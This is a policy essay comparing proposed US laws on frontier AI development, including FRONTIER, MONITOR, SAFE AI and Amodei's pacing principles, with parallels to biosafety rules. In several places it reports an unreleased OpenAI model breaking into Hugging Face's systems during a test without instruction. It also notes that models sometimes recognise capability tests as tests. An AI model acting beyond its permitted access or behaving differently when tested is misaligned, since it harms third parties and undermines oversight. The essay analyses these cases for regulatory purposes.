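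Penalties need to be large enough to matter, and regulators need to be able to impose them before a disaster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor. Cutting federal funding can hurt a university but not a company that receives none. The state AI laws allow modest fines but don't let officials stop a training run.

Regulators also need a way to tell whether the rules are working when catastrophes are rare. Counting minor accidents can mislead them. The National Academies point out that offshore oil companies may prevent ordinary injuries without reducing the risk of an explosion. On the day in 2010 that the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 workers, visiting managers had praised its seven years without a serious injury. The National Academies recommend tracking near misses and other warning signs, although these may not predict disasters well enough to serve as legal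 limits. NIH's draft biosafety policy would collect such reports, but the state AI laws mostly require reports only after someone has been harmed.

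## Should governments restrict development or only use?

Laws on use can deal with most of the harm people do with AI or biology, but they do little about harm that occurs before a product is finished, such as when a model breaks into another company's systems during a test or a virus escapes from a laboratory. Governments therefore need some power over development, and the dispute is over how much. By December 2026, proposals from Americans ranged from leaving developers alone to permanently banning the most capable AI systems. The main bills in Congress differed mostly in the stage at which officials could step in.

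### The case for regulating only use

Supporters of restricting only use want the law to punish people who do harm with a technology and leave everyone free to build it. A developer can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model, and the same model can help one person write malware and another remove it. Fraud, hacking and poisoning are already crimes, whatever tool the criminal used. Rules on building also burden many developers whose work never hurts anyone.

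Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House and now works at OpenAI, argued in 2024 against SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Ball wanted the law to govern people's conduct with AI rather than the models themselves, and warned that the bill would discourage developers from publishing models for anyone to use. OpenAI could gain from lighter rules on development, but Ball held these views before working there.

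The view that governments should restrict only the use of AI gained ground in the first half of 2026, and AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) identifies three measures that reflect it. In May, Colorado repealed a broad law on high-risk AI that had bound both developers and the businesses using their systems, and adopted narrower rules focused on use. In June, President Trump invited AI companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before wider release, but did not restrict how they built them. The same month, a draft bill in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating development.

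Laws that restrict only use work best when someone has chosen to do wrong. American computer-crime law mostly punishes people who intentionally break into a system. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no customer was using them and no employee had told them to attack the company. A court might still order a developer to pay compensation, but only after the damage, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. In biology, a strict use-only rule would let someone build a contagious virus and would apply only once the virus was out.

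The boundary between use and development also blurs when a company uses one AI model to build the next.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Lawyers call it preemption when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. States could still have regulated the deployment and use of AI, and would have kept their general laws on matters such as privacy, civil rights and product liability.

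However, the draft would have imposed federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. They would have had to publish and follow a safety framework covering both internal and outside deployment, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire auditors licensed by CAISI. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. AI Central's view that the draft left development to developers therefore describes the powers states would have lost better than the duties the largest companies would have had.

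Rep. Lori Trahan's office presented this as moving the best state rules to the federal level. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says the draft would have "federalized" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated media. It would have replaced the watermarking rule only with voluntary standards.

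Technology companies want a single national rulebook because otherwise they must follow many different state laws. Their trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the savings estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

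The draft offered more in return than that moratorium had, but many safety advocates thought it still conceded too much. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged it harmful overall because of the preemption. If the federal auditors had proved weak, no state could have passed a stronger rule on development until the three years ended. Companies also disliked parts of the draft, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections to the auditing and data-sharing duties.

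### How the FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft

The sponsors split up the draft because, as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The parts on research and education went to the House Science Committee, while the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

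By then they had narrowed the preemption. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan went further and published a summary of a revised version. Federal law would override weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of that month, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

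The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fix several weaknesses in the state laws. A developer's framework would have to cover every decision to use a frontier model internally, not only decisions to use it "extensively", a word the state laws don't define. Developers would have to report the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face might well count as a loss of control. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the criteria for when a changed model needs a new report, a decision that state laws leave to the company.

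The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess them. It would get unredacted records and access to staff, and would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including for internal use. This assessment is more demanding than the Illinois audit, which tests only compliance.

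The bill's test for adequate safeguards is loose. Safeguards pass if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill gives no method for estimating either. An assessor who expected a model to cure a common cancer could approve a risk that another would consider intolerable.

Three details of the July text also suit a product law better than a law on development:

- The framework, audit and internal-use reports apply only to a developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. A company that spent $5 billion on a model and sold nothing would escape them.
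- The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a model. Weekly retraining of an unreleased model might never count.
- Officials could raise the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold by regulation but could not lower it, so only Congress could adjust the law as training becomes more efficient.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Two stronger proposals appeared around the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had outlined their SAFE AI Act in November and followed it with a discussion draft. Maloy is a Republican, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

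| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models or safeguards | Licensed private organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main routine control | The company's own framework, with outside assessment | Government approval before release | Federal safety standards, with tests before internal or outside use |
| Direct limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if CAISI imposes them |
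| Stronger state laws | Survive in the revised version | Survive | Survive |

All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards.

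The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This would cover cases in which it is hard to identify a culprit under use-only law. Its sponsors call the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

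Its main weakness is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, they would improve about as much in those 18 months as they did in three years at the earlier pace.

### Approving a release and controlling what comes before it

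Requiring approval for releases gives officials leverage over companies that want to sell a model, but it doesn't restrict models that companies keep for themselves. A company's staff could use a model for months before its release is reviewed. Some of the smaller bills cover only releases. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with one possible extension, to review a powerful model before its release, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

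A bill written in response to an internal incident can still fail to cover it. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Department of Homeland Security order that a dangerous system be slowed or shut down. But the bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, and OpenAI's prototype was unreleased and in a structured test.

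Giving regulators power over internal deployment would close that gap. Under the SAFE AI draft, evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff used it. FRONTIER relies on reports and outside assessment, backed by an emergency power. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict development if a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power is useful in a crisis, but officials would need evidence of the danger early enough to act, and most of that evidence would come from the company.

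Training is harder to control because officials must rely partly on forecasts of a model's abilities when the run begins. An official could sensibly refuse to let a run start if the company had no way to protect the model's weights, but would need much more confidence in the forecasts to refuse because of what the model might learn to do.

Only the SAFE AI draft would also let officials limit the pace of development. CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs such as computing power. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to check, but a limit on capability growth would depend on tests that models can sometimes recognise as tests.

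### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" on 30 November. The essay proposes five principles for a law on companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set out in detail:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as at release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
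2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies. Officials could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access close to that of an employee.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
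5. Officials could stop the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but proposes no specific thresholds.

The first principle would help regulators most if companies had to send them the assessment made when training begins. Regulators would then know about a model before it could do any work, which would help solve the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe.

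Zvi Mowshowitz supports these assessments but doubts they would bind a company that wanted to evade them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps its own separate policy. A company could similarly send officials a risk assessment that had little effect on its decisions.

Amodei also wants federal law to be a floor in most areas, and thinks that obeying it shouldn't protect a careless company from lawsuits. This is considerably stronger than the draft bill Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers, which *Politico* published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged that draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Anthropic may have changed its mind in the six weeks between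 the leak and the essay. But an essay commits the company to less than a bill does, so the legislation its lobbyists support next will be better evidence of what it wants.

### What a waiting period would do

The wait would stop a new model from immediately speeding up work on the next one, but it would not stop the work. Suppose a company would need 180 days to develop its next model with the help of its old one, and 90 days with the help of its new one. Under a 60-day wait, staff would do a third of the work with the old model and the remaining two-thirds with the new one:

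60 + (2/3 × 90) = 120 days

The company would therefore lose 30 days to the wait. It would lose 45 days to a 90-day wait, and seven to the 14-day wait that Anthropic is now trying.

The effect grows as AI gets better at research. If the new model could finish the whole job in nine days, a 60-day wait would stretch that to 66:

60 + (2/3 × 9) = 66 days

These figures are invented, but they show why the idea is attractive. A fixed wait slows development only slightly while AI is a modest help. It also prevents the most extreme acceleration, when people would have the least time to study each model before it helped build another.

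A company could weaken the rule in at least two ways. It could release many small upgrades to its staff, none "much more capable" than the last. To prevent this, each upgrade would have to be compared with the last model that had completed a wait. The company could also describe ordinary research as safety work. The two often overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Someone would need to see what staff were doing with the model, so the waiting period depends on the evaluators in the third principle.

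Anthropic has also put off the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and may delay it further. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

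### Bans, smaller measures and no new law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think slowing down is not enough. In September they announced a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". Their summary defines this as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that is capable enough to dominate people, for example by overthrowing the US government. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Casar repeated after Amodei's second essay that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

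The definition would need a lot of work. Current models beat experts at some tasks and fail at others, and the first part of the definition doesn't specify how many tasks would be enough. The definition is also a trait trigger, like Canada's rule for crops. Nobody can test a model for superintelligence until it exists, but a ban on development has to take effect before then. Officials would have to rely on a warning sign such as training computation or results at checkpoints. A ban on mirror bacteria would be much easier to write, because a cell either has mirror-image chemistry or does not.

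Whether a ban is worth these difficulties depends mainly on whether companies can build such systems safely. Amodei believes they can, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. Someone who thinks control is impossible could reasonably accept an overbroad ban, since a ban that came too late would be useless.

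Others want much less restriction. *The Launch Sequence*, a 2025 collection from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, concentrates on public defences such as rewriting vulnerable software and detecting new pathogens early. These defences also help against foreign developers and natural epidemics, and they restrict nobody's research. But they give officials no new information about what is happening inside a company. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would address that gap without restricting anything, by having CAISI track how far AI systems can develop other AI systems, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

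President Trump opposes robust regulation altogether. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. He prefers voluntary commitments, including the September accord, which he called "morally binding". Schiff argues in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that AI companies face a collective action problem, in which each may want to be careful but fear that a less careful rival will overtake it. This answers Trump's question, because a company can want a rule that binds its rivals even if it would not follow it alone.

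### Chilled research and unskilled regulators

Rules on development could stop useful experiments as well as dangerous ones, partly because cautious lawyers advise staff to avoid anything close to what the rules prohibit. The AI bills limit this risk by covering very few companies, with thresholds such as 10²⁶ FLOP and $1 billion in spending that no doctoral student would reach. The risk is greater inside the largest companies, where a strict rule on internal use might delay the safety research it was meant to encourage. Amodei's exemption for safety work is a sensible response.

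The objection is stronger in biology, because a small laboratory can do a very dangerous experiment cheaply. Lawmakers therefore can't simply exempt everyone below a spending threshold, but they can match the rules to the organism and the experiment, as containment levels already do. Clear definitions also help, as they did with British embryo licensing. The vague terms in the new American policy on risky pathogen research may deter permitted research.

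Regulators may also lack the skill to use the powers Congress gives them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this criticism of the July bill, which would give a new Under Secretary 180 days to write several sets of technical rules. The June draft did more to prepare the regulator, as it would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which had $15 million, and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

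Licensed private assessors would reduce the need for government experts, but the government would still need someone who can recognise a bad assessor. According to PolicyRisk, FRONTIER would also give assessors broad immunity from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few firms would take on the work without some protection, but immunity this broad would leave the threat of losing their licence as almost the only thing keeping assessors careful.

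Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about the officials who could shut it down. He says these officials would become a single point of failure. This is a good argument for giving regulators narrow powers, requiring them to explain their decisions in writing, and allowing appeals to a court. Trahan's office offered another safeguard when it defended the June draft, saying that state attorneys general could also enforce the rules so that the federal government would not be a single point of failure.

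Regulators can draw on more expertise in biology than in AI, since universities and health agencies have employed biosafety specialists for decades. The more serious problem in biology has been regulators' lack of independence. For example, the agencies running the select-agent programme also ran laboratories that it regulated.

### Incumbents and free speech

Le Pogam also argues that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep others out. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, gives the usual reply that tying coverage to development spending lets smaller innovators avoid federal red tape.

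FRONTIER's spending threshold protects small companies while they stay small. Suppose compliance costs any covered company $20 million a year. A newcomer that has just reached the threshold of $1 billion over three years would spend about 6% of its annual development budget on compliance, while a company with a $10 billion annual budget would spend only 0.2%. Duties that increase gradually with size would help, and FRONTIER reserves its heaviest ones for developers that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over three years.

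The advantage to incumbents is at least as strong in biology, where small DNA suppliers have the most trouble affording screening. Lawmakers can't solve this by exempting small suppliers, because dangerous customers could then buy from them.

American courts might strike down some rules on free-speech grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that it also protects publishing model weights, although weights are long lists of numbers that people can't read as they read code. Companies might also object to a law requiring them to publish opinions about their products' dangers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, flagged the June draft's implications for free expression as a subject for later work.

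The strength of the free speech objection depends on the rule. A ban on publishing a model, or a rule on which opinions it may express, would be hard to defend in court. A requirement to lock up the weights or cut a test off from the internet regulates conduct, and a requirement to report confidentially to an agency doesn't force anyone to speak to the public. In biology, the same distinction separates growing a virus from describing how to grow it, which is speech. In 2011, the US government's biosecurity advisers made a nonbinding request that journals leave out details of the bird flu experiments, and both papers appeared the following year.

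### Secrecy and work moving abroad

A company can break a development rule without its customers noticing. Mowshowitz adds that even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect, and that this has limited employee-like access. If officials can't tell whether companies are complying, the rule mainly burdens the honest ones.

Legal rights of access would help more than invitations do. Under FRONTIER, an assessor could ask for unredacted records and would have to report any material limit on what it saw. Computer logs can show which model staff used and when, which is most of what an inspector needs to check a waiting period. A frontier training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, so a company would struggle to hide that one was happening, though it could still hide the run's purpose.

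Secrecy is a worse problem in biology than in AI. Officials found the unlicensed laboratory in Reedley by chance, and governments could not realistically hire enough inspectors to search every building where someone might grow a virus. DNA suppliers can see some of this work through the orders they receive, which is another reason to require them to screen orders from private customers as well as federally funded ones.

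The last objection is that strict rules would send development to other countries or let them take the lead. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump replied to Amodei's first essay that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook". Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

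A waiting period could use up a lead of that size. In the earlier example, a 60-day wait added 30 days to each new model. A company that developed three models a year would lose about three months annually, so a six-month lead would last two years if Chinese developers kept up their pace. That is close to the worst case, because the wait would apply only to much more capable models, and tighter controls on chips and on remote access to data centres, both of which Amodei supports, could slow Chinese developers too. But the calculation shows that a long American slowdown would eventually require some agreement with China.

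This objection hardly applies to the rules that cause the least delay. Reporting a training run, protecting the weights and isolating dangerous tests would take days or weeks of a six-month lead. Better security would also make it harder for a foreign government to steal the model, and such a theft would end the lead immediately.

Biological research can move abroad more easily than AI development because a laboratory does not need a huge data centre or scarce chips. American funding rules may just shift an experiment to a country with weaker containment, and a virus that escaped there could still reach the United States. Common international standards therefore matter even more for dangerous pathogens than for AI, though a government that refuses to fund an experiment at least does not make it more likely.
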